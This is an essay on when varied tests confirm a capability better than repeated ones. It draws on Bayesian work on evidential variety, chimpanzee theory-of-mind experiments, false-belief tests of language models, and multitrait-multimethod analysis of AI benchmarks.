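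Unanimity is suspicious only when honest sources would sometimes err. Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, points out in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) that if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, everyone would expect them to agree. Similarly, a strong model's perfect score on a hundred simple sums needs no special explanation, but a perfect score on a hundred problems that experts often get wrong might need one.

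Two changes to the pot example also carry over to tests:

- If 80% of the pots with the added element were British, a long run of positives would bring the probability to 80% instead of 50%. Likewise, if capable models are better at finding a shortcut, a perfect record that points to the shortcut still says something in favour of the capability.
- If the laboratory test remained slightly informative for those pots, the probability of a British origin would fall and then slowly rise towards certainty. A shortcut that works a little less well for models without the capability would have the same effect, but the evaluator might need a great many tests to see it.

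Repeating a test cannot remove a fault that every repetition shares, as an example from cryptography by Gunn and colleagues shows. Security software often checks that a number is prime with a test that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should cut the chance of a wrong acceptance to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error that flips one bit of the program could make it accept every number, and Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. After about 21 repetitions, the memory error is the larger risk, and more repetitions hardly reduce the total. Error-correcting memory does reduce it, because it fixes flipped bits.

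### When a repeat confirms more than a new aspect

Proposition 3 of Claveau and Grenier gives the conditions under which passing two tests of the same aspect of a capability confirms that capability more strongly than passing two tests of different aspects.

The result depends on an aspect's sensitivity, *p*, and its specificity, 1 − *q*, which is the probability that the aspect does not hold if the model lacks the capability. Proving unfamiliar theorems is probably a very specific sign of mathematical reasoning, since a model that can't reason will almost never do it. It is less sensitive, because many models that reason well enough for other purposes can't prove such theorems.

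With a shared shortcut, two different aspects give stronger confirmation if and only if

*rpq* + *b*(*p* + *q* − 1) > 0.

With separate shortcuts, the condition is

(*r*² + 2*rb*)*pq* + *b*²(*p* + *q* − 1) > 0.

Every term is positive except possibly the one in *p* + *q* − 1, which is negative only when specificity exceeds sensitivity. Repeating a test can therefore be better than varying it only for aspects where this holds, and only if the negative term outweighs the other. That is most likely when sensitivity is low, the tests are often unsound and unsound tests tend to give a pass.

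Claveau and Grenier find that repeating a test gives stronger support than running a different one in 28% of the possible combinations of *p*, *q*, *r* and *α* when the tests share their reliability, and in 18% when their reliability is independent. These are shares of a mathematical space, and Claveau and Grenier warn against reading them as probabilities. But the condition on specificity is not unusual. They cite a review of medical screening tests in which specificity was higher than sensitivity more often than it was lower. Very hard AI benchmarks plausibly also have higher specificity than sensitivity.

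In one of their numerical cases, translated to AI models, the capability is mathematical reasoning, and its two aspects are proving unfamiliar theorems and finding counterexamples to false conjectures. Each aspect holds for 33% of capable models and 1% of others. The tests have a 75% chance of being sound and an 8% chance of sharing a shortcut.

| | After one pass | After a second pass on the same aspect | After a pass on the other aspect |
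|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the capability | 79% | 79% | 67% |
| Probability of the shortcut | 39% | 39% | 67% |

Only about 21% of models would pass the first test. A pass raises the probability of the capability from 50% to 79%, and that of the shortcut from 8% to 39%. Repeating the test doesn't change these probabilities, because the result has to be the same. A pass on the other aspect is also unlikely, because even a capable model that can prove theorems has only a one-in-three chance of being able to find counterexamples too. A single shortcut therefore becomes a better explanation than two uncommon skills.

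The counterexample test is still worth running, rather than repeating the first test, because its result will raise or lower the estimate, while a repeat can't change it. If the model failed the counterexample test, that would rule out the shortcut and raise the probability of the capability to about 96%. Proposition 3 compares the two pairs only for the case where the model has passed every test.

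The effect is milder when the shortcuts are separate. In Claveau and Grenier's example of this case, one pass gives 66%. Passing a second test of the same aspect raises this to 85%, whereas passing a test of another aspect raises it only to 79%. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a rule of thumb with frequent exceptions.

### Random errors and fixed biases

The exceptions depend heavily on how unreliable tests behave, and philosophers developed the current models of this behavior in response to a series of objections. Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, doubted that probability theory had explained the value of varied evidence at all. On one popular account, evidence is varied to the extent that learning one result does not make the next more probable. Wayne's counterexample is the weekend in November 1974 when physicists at two accelerators independently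 discovered the same new particle. The two results were closely correlated, yet they supported the theory of the time more strongly than a wide range of unsurprising measurements did.

Wayne also argued that judgements of variety depend on background theory, which the account left out. Before James Clerk Maxwell's theory, physicists reasonably regarded light and electromagnetism as different subjects, but afterwards they saw them as closely related. Similarly, a grammar test and an arithmetic test can look varied until somebody notices that a model can pass both by choosing the longest option.

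Wayne also criticized Horwich's eliminative account. He found it circular when every hypothesis either entails the evidence or rules it out, because the account then defines variety as eliminating more rivals and explains its value in the same way. For hypotheses that only make evidence more or less probable, he offered the numerical counterexample that Fitelson later judged unfair. His doubts therefore count more against the definitions of variety than against varying tests. He himself noted that these accounts had missed Clark Glymour's idea that varied tests reduce the chance of a spurious agreement between hypothesis and evidence.

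Hartmann and Bovens focused on the reliability of the source. In a simplified version of their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random with probability *α*. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being reliable (*r*), and *α* is also 20%. Two positive reports from separate sources raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 84%, but two from the same source raise it to 88%. An unreliable source would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeat is good evidence that the source is reliable. Two positive reports from one source support the hypothesis more than two from separate sources whenever (1 − *α*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 0.5.

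Claveau objected that scientific sources rarely fail at random. An economist might try to learn about French unemployment from the correlation between the prices of two kinds of fish in Rotterdam. The data are worthless for this, but repeating the calculation will give exactly the same number. Under the random model, someone who knew the data were worthless could not use the first result to predict the second. Similarly, when physicists appeared to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011, repeating the measurement with the same equipment would have persuaded few colleagues, because everyone suspected that the equipment had a constant error.

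Claveau instead assumed a fixed bias, which means that a second report from the same source adds nothing. In the example just given, two reports from one source leave the hypothesis at 69%, while two from separate sources still raise it to 84%. Claveau proved that, in this model, reports from separate sources always support the hypothesis more strongly than reports from a single source, as long as the sources have some chance of being reliable.

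That defended the thesis only for sources that are either fully dependent or fully independent. Claveau also defined a scale of partial independence between the two, and found that more independence sometimes lowered confirmation. This happened only if a source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable, so he suggested that the lesson might be to avoid extremely unreliable sources. Claveau and Grenier then applied the scale to tests of different aspects. Their numerical results included exceptions at every level of reliability, which made the problem look much more serious.

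Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces these failures to the scale used to measure independence, which produces negative probabilities for some values. For example, if a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and unreliable sources lean towards a positive report 90% of the time, then at one point on the scale the probability that one source is reliable and the other positively biased is about −0.03%. Landes replaces it with a linear scale from fully shared to fully independent reliability, and proves that with this scale, more independence always increases confirmation in Claveau's model.

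Landes concedes that some of the counterexamples involve no negative probabilities, but blames the peculiar shape of Claveau's curves and asks for a scale that works for all values. Landes's straight line is also easier to interpret for two tests, because it gives some probability to their sharing every fault and the rest to their sharing none. His criticism seems right about partial independence, but it does not affect Proposition 3 or the shared-shortcut calculation, which compare only the two ends of the scale. Landes also confined his proofs to two reports. With ten tests, a small chance of a shared fault can still make a longer perfect record weaker evidence than a shorter one, as the example of a 10% suspicion shows.

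Claveau's fixed bias describes a benchmark shortcut better than random error does, because a model can use the same shortcut again when the test is repeated, as Hans did. Random error better describes lucky guesses and AI agents whose results vary from run to run, and repeating a test does help in those cases.

However, most shortcuts sometimes fail, and most sound tests make some errors. Osimani and Landes (2021) allow for both in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. In their model, a biased source is more likely than a reliable one to give a positive report, whether or not the hypothesis is true, but it can also give a negative one. Repeating one source is better than using two only if the biased source has a lower ratio of false to true positives than the reliable one. A shortcut that lets nearly every model pass has a ratio close to 1, while a sound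 test that 90% of capable models and 10% of others pass has a ratio of 0.11. So for a strong shortcut, two tests with separate faults are still better than one test given twice.

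## Two disputes over tests of understanding other minds

For more than twenty years, psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about whether a varied set of chimpanzee experiments has many separate faults or one shared fault. The experiments test for theory of mind (often called mindreading), the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing and wanting to others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers now ask the same about language models, often using tests written for children.

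### Competing for food

In the 1990s most comparative psychologists thought that chimpanzees did not understand what others could see. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy had let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people. The animals chose someone facing them over someone with her back turned, but they begged as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that the task was the problem, because chimpanzees seldom help each other to food that one animal could keep for itself but often compete for it.

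Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages on either side of a third cage, which held two opaque cloth bags as barriers. An experimenter placed a piece of fruit beside one bag, on the subordinate's side. The subordinate always watched, and could see whether the dominant was able to watch. A dominant usually takes any food it knows about, so a subordinate that understood what the dominant had seen should go for the fruit more often when the dominant had not seen it hidden.

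In the "uninformed" condition, the dominant's door was closed while the fruit was hidden. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant watched the fruit being hidden, but the experimenter then closed its door and moved the fruit to the other bag. Each condition had a matching control in which the dominant saw everything.

The study paired nine subordinates with different dominants, for 33 pairings in all. Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching controls. In each comparison, eight of the nine did better when the dominant lacked the information, and one did equally well either way. In some control trials, subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, looking across at the dominant's closed door.

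Hare and colleagues had checks against several simpler explanations:

| Simpler explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The subordinate reacted to the dominant's movements | The dominant's door stayed shut until the subordinate entered the middle cage |
| The subordinate learned the right response during the experiment | Results did not change detectably over four sessions |
| Dominants competed less when they had not seen the food | They approached about as often in every condition |
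| The sight of a dominant watching frightened the subordinate | The subordinate saw the dominant watching in both the misinformed condition and its control |
| The dominant claimed a place by staring at it | In an earlier study, subordinates neither sought nor avoided the place where only the dominant could see food |

In a second experiment, a dominant always watched the hiding, but on some trials the experimenters then replaced that dominant with one that had not watched. Seven of the eight subordinates got more of the fruit after a replacement, and the eighth showed no difference. A rule such as "avoid food that was hidden while a dominant watched" can't explain this, because a dominant watched every time.

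A third experiment failed. It used two pieces of fruit, and the dominant had seen where only one was, but subordinates showed no clear preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues noticed that many dominants had started to follow the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. This happened in 34% of trials and made what the dominant had seen irrelevant. Tracking two items might also have been too difficult. Both explanations are reasonable, but Hare and colleagues offered them only after seeing the result.

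### One rule per experiment, or one for all

By 2008 there were many more experiments. Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, listed ten kinds of study on goals and intentions and sixteen on perception and knowledge. In two of them, chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor. They preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. When the human had her head down and could only hear them, they preferred a silent door to a noisy one.

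Call and Tomasello accepted that a learned rule about behaviour could explain almost any one of these results. For example, a chimpanzee might have learned that food behind a barrier is safe to take. But explaining all the results this way would take many different rules, each proposed after the result was known, without evidence that the animals had had the experiences needed to learn them. This is the argument from varied tests, with learned rules as the shortcuts, and it assumes that the shortcuts are separate.

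Call and Tomasello thought that such rules could not explain three imitation experiments at all, because a rule that predicts what someone will do does not specify what an animal should copy. In one experiment, chimpanzees raised by humans saw a person switch on a light with a foot. When their turn came, the chimpanzees quite often used a foot too if the person's hands had been free, but mostly used their hands if the person's hands had been full.

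In their review, Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Chimpanzees treated a misinformed rival the same way as an uninformed one, although a misinformed rival should predictably go to the wrong place.

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already argued in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that no number of experiments of this type could settle the question. To judge that a rival has seen some food, a chimpanzee must notice something observable, such as the rival facing the food. It must also expect a rival that has seen food to go and get it. But an animal that knows both can skip the step about seeing and expect rivals that were facing food to go and get it. Philosophers call this the logical problem, and Povinelli, Vonk and Derek Penn developed it in later papers.

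It applies to the second food experiment too. Povinelli and Vonk imagine that a dominant called Joe watches the hiding and that Mary then replaces him. A mindreading subordinate would think that Mary doesn't know where the food is. A behaviour-reading subordinate would expect an animal that was present and facing the food to go for it, and would not expect this of Mary, who was absent. Further controls of the same sort do not help, because each creates a new observable difference that the animal could use.

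If this is right, every result is equally probable whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour, so all 26 kinds of study together have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, made a related case against the older evidence, much of which was anecdotal. She imagined three observers who each see an animal trick another and snatch its food. The first animal grooms its victim and grabs the food when the victim lies down. The second waits until its victim is sexually excited, and the third until its victim has run off after a thrown object. All three observers might call this intentional deception. But the animals may merely have learned to snatch food from others that are lying down, excited or leaving. In that case, the three behaviors would be alike only in how people describe them.

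Heyes argued that varied evidence supports mindreading only if mindreading explains each result better than the alternatives do. She still recommended triangulation, which combines tests that are each fallible in a different way.

The dispute therefore depends on what kind of behaviour reading the sceptics have in mind. Call and Tomasello have a good answer to the idea that chimpanzees learned a separate rule for every situation, but a weaker one to the idea that they have a single general concept covering all of them. The philosopher Robert Lurz has suggested such a concept, "direct line of gaze", which would cover barriers, turned heads and opaque tunnels. As in the calculation for a shared shortcut, more experiments on seeing would do little to rule it out. But the silent door counts against it, because a line of gaze has nothing to do with noise.

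### Simplicity and severe tests

Both sides have claimed their explanation is simpler. Supporters of the mindreading explanation say it replaces many rules with one ability. Sceptics say a mindreader needs everything a behaviour reader needs, plus concepts of mental states, so the simpler explanation leaves out those concepts.

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed deciding between them by giving the same chimpanzees the tunnel test and the door test in quick succession. A chimpanzee that reads minds would handle both with the same thought, that the human might notice, so success on one test should make success on the other more likely, even after allowing for what the animal could see and hear in each. A chimpanzee that uses two unrelated rules should show no such connection.

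Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, doubts that this would work. A behaviour reader could also have a single concept, such as being detected, that covers both cases. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, so the concept need not be about minds. An animal that had learned to avoid detection would show the same connection between the tests as a mindreader. Sober's experiment could therefore rule out a collection of unrelated rules but not a unified understanding of behaviour.

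Andrews concludes that sceptics have made the behaviour reader so capable that nothing it does could distinguish it from a mindreader. She suggests that in some cases, knowing the regularities in behaviour is the same as knowing about mental states. That seems right if having a capability means succeeding across the situations the word covers. Someone who thinks mindreading requires a particular kind of internal representation would not accept it.

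Andrews pointed out in an earlier paper, *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005), that the sceptics' argument also applies to children. In a well-known test, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in one place, and someone moves it while he is away. Children who say that Maxi will look in the original place may understand that he has a false belief, or they may only have noticed that people look for things where they left them. Psychologists do not usually conclude from this that the test is uninformative about children, and Andrews thinks they should apply the same standard to chimpanzees.

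Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, defends the experiments using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A result is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the test would probably have given a different result had the hypothesis been false. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. This is good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms, but no evidence that the loss was under half a kilogram, because the scale would not have registered a loss of 800 grams.

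Halina argues that the experiments severely tested the mindreading hypothesis, since chimpanzees could have failed any of them. She argues that they did not test the behaviour-reading hypothesis, because sceptics count both successes and failures in its favour. She compares the sceptics' reasoning to firing at a board and then drawing a target around the holes.

This shows that the experiments do not support behaviour reading, but it is less clear that they support mindreading. The experiments are severe in the relevant sense only if chimpanzees that could not read minds would probably fail them, but a good behaviour reader would probably pass. Halina's figure of more than 95% for the severity of a typical experiment concerns a different risk, that the difference between conditions arose by chance. The mindreading hypothesis was also less likely to be rejected than she suggests, because its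 supporters did not abandon it when the third food experiment failed.

Probabilities make her point about vagueness stronger. Suppose mindreading gives each result an 80% chance, while behaviour reading is so vague that it gives each result only a 50% chance. One success is then 1.6 times as probable under mindreading as under behaviour reading, and ten successes are about 110 times as probable. The figure of 110 is much too high if one concept, such as detection, would produce all ten.

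Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, adds that no single experiment could meet the sceptics' demand. Even humans must rely on observable cues to read minds, so a sceptic can always claim that an animal is responding to the cues without attributing a mental state. She proposes looking at many experiments together. If chimpanzees respond in the same way to closed eyes, turned heads and opaque barriers, and the only thing these have in common is that someone can't see, the chimpanzees are probably responding to that.

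She concedes that an observable cue common to all the experiments would undermine this evidence, but she proposes that sceptics should have independent evidence for a suggested shortcut before asking others to run expensive new controls. An unspecified set of inborn rules doesn't meet this standard, but an early criticism of the food experiments did. Critics suggested that a subordinate might avoid a piece of food because the dominant had been allowed to approach it and had scared the subordinate away, and researchers already knew that subordinates reacted to dominants this way.

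### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment in which a rule learned from watching others would be useless. Chimpanzees would first wear two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that looked the same from the outside except for their red or blue rims. Two people, one in each pair, would then face some food as it was hidden, and the chimpanzee would choose which person's information to use. Because the chimpanzee would never have seen anyone else wearing the goggles before the test, it could not have learned how people behave in each colour, and would have to draw on its own experience of seeing or not seeing. Povinelli and Vonk recommended a version with coloured buckets.

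Andrews thinks a chimpanzee could also pass this test without understanding seeing. It might learn that it can't do things while wearing the blue bucket, and infer that a person wearing it can't hand over food. Similarly, someone who eats a berry while alone and falls ill can predict that it will make others ill, without thinking about their minds. Vonk replied that a bucket does not restrict a chimpanzee's movements. Andrews answered that, if so, even a chimpanzee that understood seeing would have no reason to expect a person wearing the bucket to be less able to give it food.

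Andrews suggested a different kind of test, in which a chimpanzee has to explain odd behavior. The experimenter would secretly swap a familiar see-through bucket for an opaque one that looked the same. Another chimpanzee would put it on and behave strangely, and the first might then inspect the bucket to find out why. The result would be harder to interpret, since the animal might only be looking for something physically wrong with the bucket.

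Andrews reports that chimpanzees passed a version of the goggles test in 2015 and ravens passed one in 2016. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes a similar test that dogs failed. The versions differed, but the dogs' failure suggests that a lifetime of watching others is not enough to pass. The remaining alternative explanation is also much narrower than the original one. It still requires the animal to apply what it learned from its own experience to someone else, which is a large part of what researchers wanted to show.

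Some of the disagreement is about how to define theory of mind. *Vicarious representation* describes only one point of consensus in this literature, that chimpanzees have a theory of mind on some definitions and lack it on others. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* adds that the usual test for children would not settle the question, because its clearest versions require language and test the understanding of belief rather than seeing. Language models can take tests that require language, and researchers began with this one.

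### False-belief stories for language models

Michal Kosinski was among the first to report that language models could pass false-belief tests. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the tests, which made it unlikely that a model had memorised the answers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)*, GPT-4 solved about as many tests as six-year-old children do. However, a model might still have passed by learning how false-belief stories usually end.

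Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by making small changes to standard stories. In one story, someone finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". A model asked what the person believes is inside should answer "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and should no longer have a false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed the original version and failed the altered one. A model that followed the story's usual pattern would answer "chocolate" both times, which is correct only for the original, so changing one detail separated the two explanations.

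Other researchers compared models with people on several tests. One battery from 2023, which researchers also gave to children aged 7 to 10, had four parts:

- A first-order false-belief story, which asks where someone will look for a moved object.
- A second-order story, which asks what one character thinks another believes.
- Seven Strange Stories, which involve sarcasm, misunderstanding and double bluffs.
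- The Imposing Memory test, which asks about chains of mental states, such as one character believing that another wants something from a third. It also has questions that need only memory for facts, so a tester can tell whether a model has lost track of the minds or just of the story.

Most models did worse than the children on some of these tests. GPT-4 did better, but its apparent level varied greatly between tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement (2026)* lists it at the level of a 6- to 7-year-old on one set of false-belief tests and above 7- to 10-year-olds on another. It equalled or beat adults on Strange Stories, but scored about 10 points below the human score of 85.4% on ToMBench, a larger benchmark. A varied battery is most clearly useful here, because any one of these results alone would have given a misleading picture of GPT-4.

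### Results with newer models

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on the 2023 battery. The models included GPT-5, Claude and Grok-4. The paper also introduced new tasks based on each of Ullman's changes. His original tasks are freely available, so newer models may have been trained on them, in which case the tasks may no longer work as controls.

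De Haan and colleagues scored the explanation as well as the answer. A model got no points for incorrect reasoning. This guards against lucky guesses, but imperfectly, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched on and off, which no other model in the study allowed. The comparison helps to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models.

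The reasoning models were consistently less affected by changes to the wording and the stories. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding correct answers and have probably not gained a new form of reasoning about minds. Their claim is about mechanism, and greater reliability across altered situations is still good evidence of a capability. It also counts directly against the explanation that Ullman's changes had supported for GPT-3.5.

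*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, also reports that leading models match people on many of these tests, but describes their performance as brittle when the format changes slightly. De Haan and colleagues directly compared reasoning models with other models, so their result is the better guide to how reasoning models handle altered stories, though only for the kinds of alteration they tried.

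Another recent benchmark, *OmniToM (2026)*, has models set out explicitly what the characters in a story believe. It reports separate scores for seven kinds of story. One part of the results shows how much a single kind can hide:

| Model | False-belief stories | Strange Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 85.8 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 58.9 | 73.1 |

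GPT-5 and Mistral-Small, a small open model, score almost equally on false-belief stories but 34 points apart on Strange Stories. Mistral-Small scores well above Llama on false-belief stories but below it on Strange Stories. The scores cannot show why Mistral-Small does so well on false-belief stories. It may have learned their usual pattern, or it may understand simple false beliefs and little else. Altered stories like Ullman's could help distinguish these explanations.

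### Variety and controls in the two cases

Passing varied tests is weaker evidence of understanding other minds in language models than in chimpanzees. Call and Tomasello could object that nobody had shown where a chimpanzee would have learned all the necessary rules. But a language model's training data may well include false-belief stories, published psychological tests and discussions of the answers, so it is quite plausible that the model learned a separate pattern for each test. This explanation also meets Halina's standard for taking a shortcut seriously, because Ullman's results are independent evidence that at least one model relied on such patterns.

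Controls, however, are much easier to make for language models than for chimpanzees. Ullman only had to change a few words to make the usual pattern and an understanding of the character lead to different answers. In most chimpanzee experiments, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, because the subject can also see whatever blocks the rival's view of the food. To separate them, Heyes had to propose giving the animals an experience they had never seen anyone else have.

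*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs (2026)* cites two criteria for a valid test, from François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The subject must have to distinguish another's mental state from its own knowledge, and simpler processes must not be able to explain success. The food experiments and the false-belief stories both meet the first criterion. Using varied tests helps meet the second, but ruling out a broad alternative explanation requires a control designed for it, and that control rules out only that alternative. A model that answers correctly when the bag is transparent is probably not just repeating the usual story, but it might still be using a general knowledge of how people behave that Povinelli would not call a theory of mind.

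The two batteries also leave out different things. The chimpanzees had to act on what a rival had seen, and nobody could ask them to explain their choice. Language models mostly answer questions about characters, and a model that correctly answers a question about what someone believes does not always act accordingly. To reveal this gap, testers would have to put the model in a situation where it must take someone else's beliefs into account when it acts, because more question-and-answer stories, however varied, would only test its answers.

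Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, during false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was actually true. This is evidence that the models represent the two separately, which a behavioural test can show only indirectly. It does not by itself establish that a model uses the information when it answers. To check that, researchers can alter the internal representation of the character's belief and see whether the answer changes.

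## How to tell whether tests are really different

Call and Tomasello could only argue that their chimpanzee experiments had separate faults. Evaluators of language models can partly check for separate faults by giving the same tests to dozens of models and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If two arithmetic tests put the models in much the same order, they probably measure something in common. That may be arithmetic, but it may also be skill at multiple choice or a general advantage that larger models have on every test.

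### Crossing capabilities with formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which helps separate what a test measures from how it measures it. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and calculates the correlation between every pair of measurements. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. In AI evaluation, the traits are capabilities, and the methods include response formats and scoring rules.

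This invented example has two capabilities and two formats, and the correlations are across a large group of models:

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, typed | Reading, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.85 | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.85 | | |
| Arithmetic, typed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 | |
| Reading, typed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

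Each number should fall in a certain place in the order:

- 0.85 is the correlation of a test with itself when the models take it twice. It should be the highest in the table, according to the criteria listed in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses the matrix.
- 0.70 is for the same capability in different formats. It should be high.
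- 0.45 is for different capabilities in the same format. It should be clearly lower than 0.70.
- 0.30 is for tests that share neither capability nor format. It should be the lowest.

Tests show convergent validity when those that measure the same capability agree even though their methods differ, as they do here at 0.70. They show discriminant validity when tests of different capabilities agree less than tests of the same one. The gap between 0.45 and 0.30 is a method effect, meaning similarity between scores that comes from a shared format or scoring rule rather than a shared capability. It is fairly small in this example. If 0.70 and 0.45 were swapped, the scores would depend more on format than on capability, and an evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests could not detect this.

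The numbers in the table come from simple addition. Suppose 30% of the variation in scores between models comes from something common to all four tests, 40% from the capability being tested, 15% from the format and 15% from chance. If these parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the parts they share. Two tests of the same capability in different formats share the common part and the capability part, so their correlation is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

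*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of a language model's behaviour into trait, method and error. The methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translating it. If translating the prompt changes a model's answers a lot but paraphrasing it changes them little, the cause is probably something about translation and not a general instability. The framework is limited to matters such as political position, where meaning changes gradually. It excludes logic, arithmetic and code, where one altered character can change the result completely, so it is little help with most tests of reasoning.

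The matrix can reveal a method effect only if some models benefit from the method more than others. If every model gains ten points by picking the longest option, the correlations between scores do not change. A good matrix is therefore no evidence against a shortcut that helps every model equally.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 existing benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran the benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Benchmark designers seldom write a typed-answer version of every multiple-choice test, so existing benchmarks do not form crossed sets. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped them by what their designers said they measured. For example, they put GSM8K and questions from a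 law school admission test under reasoning, and MMLU and a set of medical exam questions under knowledge.

They first removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored too close to the middle of the group for a ranking to mean much. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on whether models gave answers in a form the scoring program could read. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer in a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

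For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare how each pair of benchmarks ordered the models. This measures whether the same models do best on both, regardless of how hard each benchmark is.

They also looked at answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. Their formula for the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly was

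1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ))),

where *θ*ₘ is the model's level on some unobserved trait and *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. They fitted the formula to each pair of benchmarks in two ways. One gave each model a single trait level for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate level for each. They then tested both versions on the 20% of answers they had held back. The measure of success, AUC, is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate traits barely improve it, the two benchmarks seem to measure much the same thing.

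The results barely distinguished reasoning from knowledge. Excluding summarization, which was distinct, pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no more on average than pairs with different labels. Using separate traits improved AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, by 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and by 0.011 for pairs with one of each. A model's good scores on two reasoning benchmarks and three knowledge benchmarks therefore look more like five measurements of the same thing, and are weak evidence of two distinct abilities.

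Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were near or below zero. On average, the correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several things that need not go together. If it does, five bias benchmarks may each test something different rather than form a battery.

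Tests of refusal and over-refusal did separate, as their designers intended. A model scores well on a refusal benchmark by declining harmful requests, and on an over-refusal benchmark by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate traits improved AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pairing. Both scores may still reflect a single trait, caution, that raises one and lowers the other. The single-trait formula cannot represent an inverse relationship, so separate traits could improve AUC even in that case.

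### Format against concept

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender, which allows a comparison close to Campbell and Fiske's original design. If the scores measure racial bias and gender bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. Correlations between scores from the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. Gender bias may not be a single thing that all the benchmarks could measure, but their design clearly has a large effect on the rankings.

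In a broader comparison, Desai and colleagues sorted all the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that a program matches to an accepted answer, and free responses that another language model judges. They then estimated how well a shared format and a shared concept each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. Format was about twice as strong a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they used only two formats, benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

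These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format. According to the paper's list, every benchmark in this comparison judged by a language model tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark is scored another way. The split between judged and unjudged benchmarks is therefore almost the same as the split between refusal and capability benchmarks. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks agree with each other, as capability benchmarks generally do, but the analysis treats this agreement as evidence for an effect of format. Replacing the judge on four of the benchmarks hardly changed the results, but this rules out only a quirk of one judge as the explanation. The one refusal benchmark without a judge, which is multiple choice, did group with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests, which is some evidence that format matters. Measuring the effect properly would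 require asking the same questions in several formats.

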